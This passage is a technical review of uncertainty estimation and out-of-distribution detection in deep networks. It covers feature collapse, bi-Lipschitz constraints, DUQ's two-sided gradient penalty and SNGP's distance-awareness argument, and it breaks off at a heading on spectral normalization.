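# Input sensitivity in deep networks: gradient penalties, bi-Lipschitz constraints and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

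## Why distance-based uncertainty needs a network that keeps inputs apart

A neural network is input-sensitive if it gives different inputs different internal features. Some methods for estimating how far to trust a network's prediction depend on this property, because they compare the features of a new input with those of the training data and treat a large distance as a warning. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs will classify a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other, since it has no other answers. If it gives the aeroplane the same features as a cat in the training data, the distance is zero and these methods give no warning.

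The feature extractor is the part of the network before its output layer. It turns an input x, such as the pixels of an image, into a vector of numbers z = f(x), called the features. The uncertainty head takes those features and returns a prediction and an uncertainty score. Older approaches estimate uncertainty through repeated computation. A deep ensemble, for example, trains several networks and averages their outputs, which multiplies the computation required. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) gave the name "deterministic uncertainty methods" to alternatives that need only one forward pass through one network with fixed weights.

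### Uncertainty and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. A handwritten 3 may look so much like an 8 that nobody can tell which it is, and collecting more digits will not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data can reduce it. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) gives a practical test: epistemic uncertainty is high at a previously unseen input and falls once that input is added to the training set.

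An out-of-distribution (OoD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. It may belong to a class missing from the training set, like the aeroplane above, or show a known class under new conditions, such as a cartoon of a cat. A detector gives every input an uncertainty score and flags inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a random OoD input scores higher than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

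Researchers often use OoD detection to test epistemic uncertainty, but the two can differ. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that with unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian model's uncertainty about its own parameters shrinks to nothing. Unfamiliar inputs can still occur, so a high AUROC for detecting them is only indirect evidence about epistemic uncertainty.

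### What softmax confidence measures

Most classifiers end in a softmax layer. With a weight vector wₖ for each class k, it turns features into probabilities:

pₖ(x) = exp(wₖ·z) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·z)

The largest of these probabilities is the usual measure of confidence. For two classes the formula reduces to p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ − w₂)·z)). Up to a constant factor, (w₁ − w₂)·z is the signed distance from z to the decision boundary, the plane on which both classes are equally probable. The formula doesn't include the position of the training data. Confidence therefore stays the same however far z moves parallel to the boundary, and rises towards 1 as z moves directly away from it, even into a region with no training examples. For this reason, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) say in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that an ordinary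 classifier lacks distance awareness.

Softmax scores also fail to separate the two sorts of uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. The entropy of the softmax output (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across the classes) was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be, but took almost any value for the clothing.

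Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and computes an affine function, Vx + a, in each. For almost any input x, as a scaling factor α grows, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. The gap between the leading class and every other class then grows in proportion to α, so the confidence tends to 1. The result requires only that V has no identical rows, which is almost always true of a normally trained network.

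The theorem needs an unbounded input space, but pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also measured confidence on images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had a mean confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on photographed house numbers from SVHN, and 0.825 on smoothed noise. They also scaled up noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The network's confidence stayed above 95% on 99.9% of the resulting images.

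Softmax confidence is still useful, and it reached an AUROC of 0.850 in the SVHN test just mentioned. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, explain this by the specialised features that deep networks learn. An unrelated image seldom contains the patterns that the late layers respond to, so its features tend to be small or oddly combined, and they often land near the decision boundary. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar effect across eight datasets, with predictions moving towards the single cautious answer that a network would give if it had to ignore its input as inputs grew less like the training data. Adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, were among the exceptions.

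These findings do not contradict the theorem, because "far away" means different things in the two cases. Hein and colleagues magnify an input without limit, while Kang and colleagues rotate, corrupt or replace images. Kang and colleagues describe a tendency of trained networks that the softmax formula does not guarantee.

### Heads that measure distance

The obvious remedy is a head whose score depends on where the training data lie. A radial basis function network builds its output from terms that decay with the distance to each training example. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network gives nearly equal probability to every class once an input is far enough from all the training examples, so the remedy works in principle.

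For images, however, distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to similarity. The newer methods therefore measure distance between features, and they do so in several ways. DUQ, the method of van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, keeps a centroid eₖ for each class, a running average of that class's (linearly transformed) features. It scores an input by

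Kₖ = exp(−‖Wₖz − eₖ‖² / 2nσ²),

where Wₖ is a learned matrix, n the length of the centroid and σ a length scale. If Kₖ is close to zero for every class, the input fits none of them, and that is an answer softmax cannot give.

SNGP, a method by Liu and colleagues, instead uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions that gives a variance at every point once fitted to data. With a suitable kernel, the variance is small near the training features and rises towards a fixed maximum away from them. Mukhoti and colleagues fit a Gaussian density to the features of each class after training, and count an input as unfamiliar if the combined density at its features is low.

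A comparison by Pearce and colleagues shows how a density head differs from softmax in practice. If the threshold is set so that 95% of training inputs pass, softmax flags an unfamiliar input only when its features lie closer to a decision boundary than those of 95% of the training data. A density head flags any input whose features lie outside the training clusters.

### Feature collapse and the bi-Lipschitz condition

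All these heads compute their score from z alone. If f(x) = f(x′), then x and x′ receive the same score under any head, however well tuned. This failure, called feature collapse, occurs when the extractor maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to nearly the same features.

Training does little to prevent feature collapse. The loss in DUQ pulls the features of each training example towards the right centroid and pushes them away from the others, but it contains no term for inputs away from the training data. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrated the result in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. Their task had two classes, each a round cloud of points in the plane, and they tracked a grid of unrelated points through the network. An unconstrained extractor squashed the plane almost to a line. One marked point that started far from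 both clouds ended up on top of the features of one class. A Gaussian process on those features would be confident about that point, and its confidence would be justified given the features alone.

Two requirements on the extractor address this. Sensitivity means that different inputs receive different features, and it puts a lower bound on how much distances may shrink. Smoothness means that small input changes cause only small feature changes, which puts an upper bound on how much distances may grow. A map that satisfies both is bi-Lipschitz: there are constants L₁ and L₂, with L₁ above zero, such that for all inputs x and x′

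L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖.

*Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) names the fault on each side: over-sensitivity if the upper bound fails, feature collapse if the lower one does.

The upper bound is more familiar because it helps generalisation and robustness, but it does not prevent collapse. The constant function f(x) = c maps all inputs to one point, yet it satisfies the right-hand inequality for every L₂ because the distance between any two outputs is zero. The map f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ never increases a distance either, but it discards x₂. Only the left-hand inequality rules out these maps, because it forces ‖x − x′‖ to be zero whenever f(x) = f(x′).

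The protection the inequality gives depends on its constants. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest training example in feature space. A familiar input at input distance d from its nearest training example scores at most L₂d, and an unfamiliar one at distance D scores at least L₁D. The inequality guarantees that the unfamiliar input scores higher only if D/d exceeds L₂/L₁. With L₁ = 0.1 and L₂ = 2, the guarantee requires the unfamiliar input to be more than twenty times as far from its nearest training example as the familiar one is. A bi-Lipschitz network with a very small L₁ can still map different inputs to nearly the same features.

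The bi-Lipschitz condition also depends on the norm used to measure distance between inputs. Liu and colleagues write the condition for a "semantically meaningful" distance. They argue that the two bounds together usually lead a network to preserve such a distance, because the upper bound limits the effect of meaningless pixel noise and the lower bound keeps the network sensitive to meaningful changes. That seems optimistic, since an inequality in Euclidean distance treats all changes of the same size alike, whether they turn a cat into a dog or brighten the wallpaper. Postels and colleagues note that choosing a distance is hard for high-dimensional data, and that spectral normalization, the technique SNGP uses to limit how far each layer can stretch its input, corresponds to the Euclidean one. The constraint therefore brings back part of the problem that led people to measure distance between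 features instead of raw inputs.

This inequality therefore improves detection only if the trained network satisfies it with an L₁ large enough to matter, and if the distance the network preserves reflects what makes an input unfamiliar. Even if detection improves, the constraint may not be the cause, since a new method usually also changes the architecture or output layer.

Authors often take the first step for granted. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) explicitly assumes that spectral normalization makes the network bi-Lipschitz. The paper also tests an extractor that appends the raw input to the features, φ(x) = [f(x), x]. This design automatically meets the lower bound with L₁ = 1, because the appended copy alone keeps every pair of inputs as far apart as they were in the input space. The lower bound is therefore easy to meet on its own,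 but the appended copy contributes only raw input distance, with all its faults.

### A feature that training may ignore

A small example in the DUQ paper shows why no theorem about f can determine which distance is right. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped by noise, so the best possible classifier is sign(x₁). Because x₂ carries no information about the label, representing it does not improve a network's average performance, and f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ is as good a feature extractor as any.

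The input (1, 1000) has a second coordinate that lies a thousand standard deviations from anything in the training set. The extractor maps this input to the feature 1, which is typical of the training data, so every distance-based head will classify it as familiar.

By contrast, the sensitive extractor f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.1x₂) is bi-Lipschitz, with L₁ = 0.1 and L₂ = 1. The class centroids lie near (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0), and almost all training features fall within about three units of one of them. The new input maps to (1, 100), roughly a hundred units from both centroids, so any reasonable distance threshold will flag it as unfamiliar.

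Whether a model should flag an unusual x₂ depends on what x₂ measures. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give two examples. If x₁ and x₂ are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know about a wildly abnormal x₂, but the first extractor discards it. If x₂ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, discarding it is correct, and the second extractor produces a false alarm. The training data are identical in both cases, so no amount of them can determine which extractor is appropriate.

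A sensitivity constraint treats x₂ as relevant from the start. This may reduce accuracy, because the network now has to represent variation that is irrelevant to the label. When designers know that some variation is irrelevant, they can choose an architecture that accounts for it, as convolutional networks do for shifts in an object's position. But for most of the variation in photographs, nobody has listed what is irrelevant.

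### Evidence that trained classifiers discard input content

Real networks behave at least partly like the first extractor. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that is invertible from input to output and has as many numbers in its output as in its input. It uses only the first 1,000 output numbers to classify, as scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. It was about as accurate as a standard ResNet-18.

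Because the network was invertible, the researchers could combine the class scores from one image with the unused numbers from another and run the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. Gradient descent also produced near matches of the same kind for ResNet-152, an ordinary network not designed to be invertible.

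They trace the cause to the cross-entropy loss, the standard objective for classifiers. Once some features predict the label, minimizing the loss doesn't require the network to encode other content that would also predict it. To show this, they added a single pixel to handwritten digits, with its position indicating the class. A ResNet made no errors in training but misclassified 73.8% of the digits when the pixel was removed at test time. In a variant, background textures indicated the class during training but were paired with digits at random in the test images, and the error was 87.8%.

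The experiment with swapped outputs concerns the class scores, however, while a distance-based head usually uses an earlier layer that holds more information. The invertible network's complete output never collapses, because it determines the input exactly. The pictures were also constructed for the purpose. Other work extends the finding in both respects. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Feather and colleagues (2023) generated inputs to match the internal activations of over a dozen vision networks. People could still make some sense of the images that matched early layers, but those matching deep layers looked like noise to them. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes continuous paths between very different images along which a network's confidence hardly changes.

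Feature collapse also occurs with natural images. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The task did not require features that separate dogs from cats, and the features of the two groups overlapped heavily. A standard feature-based score, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, reached an AUROC of 0.537. On ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OoD images, an advantage no real detector has, and it still could not separate the harder sets cleanly. They call the remaining errors irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might have found differences that the linear one missed.

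Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much of the total failure comes from this kind of overlap. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OoD data. Softmax entropy reached a mean AUROC of 88.4%, and a density fitted to the features reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to the softmax layer and the remaining 7.4 points below 100% to feature overlap. The 7.4-point figure is probably too high, because any flaw in the fitted density counts as overlap. Even so, replacing softmax entropy with the fitted density recovered well under half of the shortfall from a perfect AUROC.

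They saw two routes for the remainder. One is to pre-train on a large dataset so that the network learns more varied features, which they thought the more promising. With a pre-trained network, the density score averaged 100.0%, though on easy pairs such as satellite images against photographs of pets. The other route is to change the network itself so that it keeps inputs apart. For this they pointed to SNGP and to DUQ, which adds a penalty on the input gradient during training.

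## DUQ: a two-sided gradient penalty

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) combines a distance-based head with a training penalty on the input gradient. The penalty is meant to prevent feature collapse, but why it would do so is less clear.

### How the head scores an input

In the larger experiments of van Amersfoort and colleagues, the extractor is a ResNet-18, a common image network, with 512 features. Each class k has its own learned matrix Wₖ, which projects the features z to a vector of length n. This lets one class ignore a feature that another class needs, so the shared extractor has less reason to discard it. The kernel

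Kₖ = exp(−‖Wₖz − eₖ‖² / 2nσ²)

equals 1 at the class centroid eₖ and falls towards 0 with distance. The class with the largest kernel is the prediction, and the distance to that centroid is the uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) writes the score as 1 − maxₖ Kₖ, which puts inputs in the same order.

The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = −Σₖ [yₖ log Kₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − Kₖ)],

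where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term supplies the pull towards the correct centroid, and the second the push away from the rest. Researchers had largely abandoned networks of this type in the 1990s, partly because the training signal faded for examples far from their centroid. Here the logarithm cancels the exponential. For the correct class, −log Kₖ is just the squared distance divided by 2nσ², so the pull gets stronger with distance.

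Gradient descent does not train the centroids. For each class, DUQ keeps a running count N of examples and a running sum m of their projected features. After each small batch of training data it updates them as

N ← γN + (1 − γ) × (number of examples of the class in the batch)
m ← γm + (1 − γ) × (sum of their projected features)

and sets eₖ = m/N. With γ between 0.99 and 0.999, a single batch barely moves a centroid. The pushing term would still drive the centroids apart indefinitely, so DUQ also penalizes large network weights.

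This head classifies as well as softmax. Without the gradient penalty, both reached 92.4% accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10, DUQ reached 94.2% and softmax 94.1%. However, DUQ's score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. When two classes overlap, training places their centroids close together and ambiguous inputs between them, so an ambiguous input can score the same as an unfamiliar one. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had no formal way to tell the two apart.

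### The penalty on the input gradient

DUQ adds the penalty to the loss. Let S(x) = Σₖ Kₖ(x) be the sum of all the kernels. Its gradient ∇ₓS records how fast S changes as each pixel changes, and the norm of the gradient is the steepest rate of change at x. The two-sided penalty is

λ(‖∇ₓS(x)‖² − 1)²,

where the weight λ sets its strength. It is zero only if the gradient norm is exactly 1, and it grows as the norm moves away from 1 in either direction. The one-sided version,

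λ max(0, ‖∇ₓS(x)‖² − 1),

acts only when the norm exceeds 1.

Drucker and LeCun introduced gradient penalties in 1992 to improve generalization, and their penalty pushed the gradient towards zero. DUQ took its two-sided penalty from work on generative networks. The upper side encourages smoothness, because a small step ε changes S by at most about ‖∇ₓS‖‖ε‖. The lower side, which the 1992 penalty lacked, discourages S from being flat at training inputs by penalizing gradients that are too small.

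Later accounts often mention only one side of the penalty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as holding the Lipschitz constant of the layers to 1. That would give smoothness, but DUQ applies the penalty to a sum of outputs, not to the layers. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the penalty as enforcing sensitivity, which detection needs, but the penalty only encourages sensitivity and does not guarantee it.

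### Why a unit gradient does not guarantee sensitivity

The earlier map f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ discards x₂ and so violates the lower Lipschitz bound. Its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so the gradient norm is always 1 and both penalties are zero.

The gap widens with the number of input dimensions. A gradient points in one direction, and small steps perpendicular to it leave S almost unchanged. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so at each training image there are 3,071 perpendicular directions in which the penalty doesn't require S to change. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their argument for the lower side "speculative" and say that collapse still seems mathematically possible, but they keep the penalty because it worked in their experiments.

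The penalty also controls S locally, around each training image, whereas feature collapse often involves inputs that are far apart. Each kernel value lies between 0 and 1, so with ten classes S lies between 0 and 10 and can increase with slope 1 over an input distance of at most 10. Two normalized CIFAR-10 images are typically several tens of units apart.

There is also a conflict with the loss. Write u for the distance ‖Wₖz − eₖ‖. The slope of the kernel with respect to u is

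dKₖ/du = −(u / nσ²) Kₖ,

which is zero at the centroid. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is zero there too, however sensitive the extractor is. The loss pulls each training example towards its centroid, and an example that arrives there, with the other kernels near zero, incurs the full penalty λ.

The CIFAR-10 settings, n = 512 and σ = 0.1, show the size of the conflict. An example with a kernel value of 0.99 lies 0.32 units from its centroid, where the slope of the kernel is only 0.062. For the gradient norm to reach 1, a small change to the image in some direction must change that distance by about 16 times as much. At a kernel value of 0.95, the factor is about 7. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by keeping examples away from their centroids or by making the network steeper around the examples.

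The second response might explain why the penalty increases sensitivity in practice. But Van Amersfoort and colleagues report no gradient norms for their trained networks, so it is unclear how closely the networks meet the target. With λ = 0.5, most CIFAR-10 test images still had kernel values very close to 1. Either the network is very steep around those images, or the gradient norm there is well below 1.

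### Why the penalty acts on the sum

A penalty on the features would be more direct, since collapse happens there. Van Amersfoort and colleagues considered this and thought it preferable at first sight, but it required too much computation. Backpropagation computes the gradient of one number at a time, so 512 features need 512 passes, while the summed kernels need one. They tried to estimate the full set of derivatives from random combinations of the outputs, which worked on a toy problem, but the estimates were too noisy for larger datasets. They settled on the sum while conceding that it is "not a priori the best place" for the penalty.

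Applying the penalty to the features would not guarantee a lower bound on their sensitivity either. The two-feature map f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0) discards x₂, even though its Jacobian, the matrix of all its derivatives, has norm 1. A lower bound requires control of the smallest stretch in any direction, but the usual matrix norms measure the largest stretch or a total over all directions.

Even a penalty that controlled sensitivity in every direction would constrain the network only locally. For example, f(x) = (cos x, sin x) has unit speed at every x, so a small change in x always changes the output. But it wraps the line around a circle, so x and x + 2π get the same features.

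### The test on two moons

Only one experiment compares all three versions (no penalty, one-sided and two-sided). It uses the two-moons dataset, which consists of two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, one for each class. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 of these points and coloured the plane by the network's certainty.

Without a penalty, the network's certainty was high even far from the data, in patches that extended from the crescents into empty space. The one-sided penalty did not help, and similar patches remained. With the two-sided penalty, certainty was high only along the crescents and low everywhere else, including the gap between them. A deep ensemble had low certainty only along a diagonal line between the classes, because its members had all learned nearly the same boundary.

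The one-sided and two-sided versions differ only in whether they push small gradients up, so this push evidently matters on the two moons dataset. This is weak evidence that it matters for photographs, because the gradient covers one of only two independent directions in the plane but one of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The evidence is also visual, with no detection score. An invertible extractor also gave a good picture on two moons, but van Amersfoort and colleagues could not make such models work on larger images.

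### Detection on images

The image experiments compare the two-sided penalty with no penalty, but not with the one-sided version, so any improvement in detection could come from added smoothness, added sensitivity, or both.

The penalty helped most clearly in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the house numbers of SVHN. With the same architecture and head, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increased the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927. This gain is large even compared with the variation between runs without the penalty, which had a standard deviation of 0.032. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the images within a CIFAR-10 class vary so much that pulling them all to one centroid strongly encourages collapse.

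A plain softmax model reached 0.906 on the same task, so the distance head without the penalty did worse than the output layer it replaced. About two-thirds of the penalty's gain was needed just to match the softmax model. An ensemble of five softmax networks reached 0.933, slightly above DUQ, and an ensemble of fifteen reached 0.942.

On FashionMNIST, with the handwritten digits of MNIST as unfamiliar inputs, DUQ's head accounted for nearly all of its improvement over a softmax model. The softmax model had an AUROC of 0.843, a five-member ensemble 0.861, and DUQ without a penalty 0.948. These averages over five runs show that the effect of the penalty depended on its weight. The second unfamiliar set, NotMNIST, contains letters in many typefaces.

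| Weight λ | Accuracy on FashionMNIST | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

The best weight improved detection of MNIST by 0.007, about as much as results varied between runs. A weight of 1.0 reduced it by 0.014, more than that variation. Detection of NotMNIST was slightly better at every weight above zero, but those scores also varied more. The drop on MNIST suggests that increasing the penalty does not steadily add the kind of sensitivity that detection needs. The penalty's conflict with the loss may partly explain the drop.

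Van Amersfoort and colleagues also mixed familiar and unfamiliar images, discarded those with the highest uncertainty, and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every unfamiliar image as an error. DUQ was more accurate than the five-member ensemble on the clothing and digits, and about as accurate on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Others have had mixed results with DUQ. Liu and colleagues trained it with a larger network, a Wide ResNet, and measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is also better. After training on CIFAR-10, DUQ beat softmax clearly at detecting SVHN (0.973 against 0.781) and narrowly at detecting CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred other classes (0.854 against 0.835). After training on CIFAR-100, it was slightly worse than softmax at detecting both SVHN (0.878 against 0.882) and CIFAR-10 (0.732 against 0.745). *Nonparametric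 Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to converge on CIFAR-100 with another large network, probably because of the gradient penalty.

DUQ also did poorly on brain signals. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tested seven methods on signals recorded while people imagined movements, and DUQ came last, behind plain softmax. These comparisons evaluate the whole method, so they cannot show whether the head or the penalty caused the poor results.

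### Choosing the weight, and what it costs

Validation accuracy cannot guide the choice of λ, because accuracy tends to fall as λ rises. The unfamiliar inputs used for testing cannot guide it either, because they are not available in advance. On FashionMNIST, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the weight that best detected NotMNIST, which was 0.05, and then tested on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they used only familiar data, and chose 0.5 by checking how well the uncertainty score separated correct from incorrect predictions on held-out images. They prefer the second procedure because it works when no unfamiliar examples are available, as with scans of a disease that nobody has seen yet.

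The two weights differ by a factor of ten. On FashionMNIST, the CIFAR-10 value would have lowered the AUROC for MNIST from 0.955 to 0.932, so fixed defaults are convenient but risky. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) set λ to 0.5 for DUQ in *probly*, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods, and used the same length scale and centroid size as the original CIFAR-10 experiment.

On CIFAR-10 the penalty reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. It also made training much slower, because minimizing a gradient means differentiating through the gradient calculation, which requires extra passes through the network at every training step. One pass through the training data took 27 seconds without the penalty and 103 seconds with it, about as long as the 105 seconds for the ensemble of five that DUQ is meant to replace. A single softmax model took 21 seconds. Once trained, DUQ was about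 four times faster than the ensemble and 25% slower than the softmax model.

### Replacing the penalty with a guarantee

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, object that a penalty gives no bounds on the Lipschitz constants, and that the trained network may not be bi-Lipschitz at all. They removed the penalty from DUQ and used an extractor with built-in bounds:

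α‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (α + β)‖x − x′‖.

The extractor computes f(x) = h(x) + αx, where h is the gradient of a learned convex function. Because that function is convex, the inner product of h(x) − h(x′) and x − x′ is never negative. Adding αx therefore ensures that f multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at least α, and limiting the slope of h puts an upper bound on this factor.

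On two moons, setting α = 2 and β = 4 kept the region of certainty closer to the crescents than DUQ did, and the region shrank further as α increased. At α = 5, however, accuracy was close to 50%, which is chance level for two classes, for every β tested. Because α controls sensitivity directly, these results show the conflict between sensitivity and classification.

The image results are harder to interpret. On FashionMNIST, their extractor raised the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.896 for detecting MNIST and from 0.900 to 0.964 for detecting NotMNIST. But the best setting in their search was α = 0, and the network then kept only 50 of its 784 output coordinates. It had a guaranteed upper bound on its sensitivity but no positive lower bound, so a guaranteed minimum sensitivity cannot explain the improvement.

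They also ran the test on images shrunk to half the width and height. For these images, α was 0.2 and the architecture did preserve a positive lower bound. The AUROC barely changed for MNIST, from 0.870 to 0.876, and rose from 0.852 to 0.960 for NotMNIST. Since detection also improved without the lower bound, the improvement may come from greater smoothness or some other feature of the new architecture.

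Kinoshita and Toyoizumi placed a convolutional version of their network in front of DUQ, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.83 to 0.89. Their AUROC for DUQ alone was about 0.10 lower than van Amersfoort and colleagues had reported, a bigger difference than the gain from adding the network.

### The objection about residual blocks

Liu and colleagues raise a different problem. A residual block adds a learned change g to its input, f(x) = x + g(x), and ResNets consist mostly of such blocks. They argue that requiring ‖∇f‖ = 1 can force g towards zero. The block would then pass its input on unchanged and contribute nothing to classification.

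A unit norm doesn't require this. A block that rotates the plane by 90 degrees computes f(x₁, x₂) = (−x₂, x₁). It preserves every distance, so its Jacobian has unit norm, but its learned part is g(x) = f(x) − x = (−x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂), which is √2 times as long as x. Any other orthogonal Jacobian, meaning one that rotates or reflects without stretching, also has unit norm.

The objection is stronger against a stricter constraint. A smooth block that has as many outputs as inputs and preserves lengths in every direction at every point can only rotate, reflect or shift the whole space, and a stack of such blocks is hardly more useful to a classifier than the identity. DUQ's constraint is much weaker, since its penalty concerns a single number at the end of the network and sets no target for any individual block.

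The accuracy figures are also evidence against a general collapse to the identity. DUQ's ResNet-18 classified 93.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the Wide ResNet that Liu and colleagues trained with the same penalty reached 94.7%, compared with 96.0% for softmax. The penalty may still make g somewhat smaller, which could explain part of the lost accuracy. In SNGP, Liu and colleagues constrain the blocks directly and limit only how far g can stretch its input, so that g has room to learn.

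## SNGP: spectral normalization with a Gaussian process output

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) applies spectral normalization to the hidden layers and replaces the final linear layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Liu and colleagues published the method in 2020. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory and repeated the main experiment, with new results that weaken the case for spectral normalization.

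### Why a model should know its training domain

The theory starts from strictly proper scoring rules, which penalize a predicted distribution so that the expected penalty is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probabilities. One example is the log score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Liu and colleagues prefer such rules to calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model can reach zero calibration error by predicting the overall class frequencies for every input.

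Ideally, a model would minimize its expected penalty over all possible inputs. The training data contain no information about labels outside the training domain, however, so Liu and colleagues minimize the worst case instead. They imagine an adversary who chooses the label probabilities outside the domain after seeing the model's prediction. The safest prediction there is uniform. With ten classes it costs log 10, about 2.3, whatever the label turns out to be. Any other prediction gives some class a probability below one tenth, and the adversary picks that class. Inside the domain, the model keeps the prediction it learned. They combine the two cases as

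p(y|x) = p_in(y|x) · P(in) + (1/K) · P(out),

where K is the number of classes and P(in) is the probability that x belongs to the training domain.

The proof minimizes the penalty separately inside and outside the domain, so it covers the case where it is known whether x lies inside. When this is uncertain, the formula is not generally optimal. Suppose a two-class model's in-domain prediction is 90% and 10%, and the input has an even chance of being in the domain. The formula gives 70% and 30%. But the adversary can choose 10% and 90% outside the domain, which makes the classes equally likely overall, so the best worst-case prediction is 50% each. Either way, the model's confidence should fall as the input becomes less likely to be in the domain.

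The adversary is also a strong assumption. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues call the uniform prediction conservative, since a non-uniform prediction is sensible when, for example, a model trained to recognize trucks is shown a pickup truck. They add that if every test input comes from the training distribution, distance to the decision boundary is a suitable measure of uncertainty. The argument for knowing the domain therefore depends on wanting protection against the worst case.

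### From knowing the domain to measuring distance

Liu and colleagues argue that a model needs a notion of distance to judge whether an input x is in the domain. They call a model distance-aware if some summary of its prediction, such as its entropy or variance, is a monotonic function of the average distance from x to the training inputs, under a suitable metric.

This step doesn't follow from the worst-case argument, which requires only an estimate of whether x is inside the domain. A density model could supply that estimate, as could a classifier trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs. The claim becomes true but empty if the metric is chosen to fit it, for instance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if they are on the same side of the domain's border and to 1 otherwise. Every model that can recognize its domain is then distance-aware by definition. If the metric is fixed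 in advance, say as Euclidean distance between pixels, distance awareness is one way to recognize the domain but not a necessary one.

The definition's use of average distance causes a separate problem. Suppose the training inputs form two equal, tight clusters on a line, at −10 and +10. The empty midpoint has an average distance of 10 from the training inputs. A training input at +10 has the same average distance, because half of the others are right beside it and half are 20 away. The 2020 paper averages squared distances, which makes the midpoint look more familiar than the training data (an average of 100 against 200). An ordinary Gaussian process is rightly more uncertain at the midpoint, so it fails the definition, even though Liu and colleagues offer it as the classic example of distance awareness. Using the distance to the nearest training inputs would fix this, and SNGP's variance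 behaves more like that distance.

The choice of metric matters more in practice, since spectral normalization preserves raw distance at best. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues sketch a "semantic" distance as a weighted sum of differences in attributes such as object type, colour and camera angle, with an expert choosing the weights. They argue that bounds on raw distance still imply looser bounds on semantic distance. For example, adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but reverses the meaning. If the semantic distance is then 100 times the raw distance, a lower bound of L₁ relative to raw distance becomes L₁/100 relative to semantic distance.

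However, their result allows a different constant for each pair of inputs. Any two inputs with different features satisfy a lower bound with some positive constant, even in an unnormalized network. A useful guarantee needs one constant for all pairs, which requires a limit on how far raw and semantic distance can diverge. They give no such limit for images or text. They acknowledge that their guarantee is loose because it treats all directions of change alike.

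### How spectral normalization works

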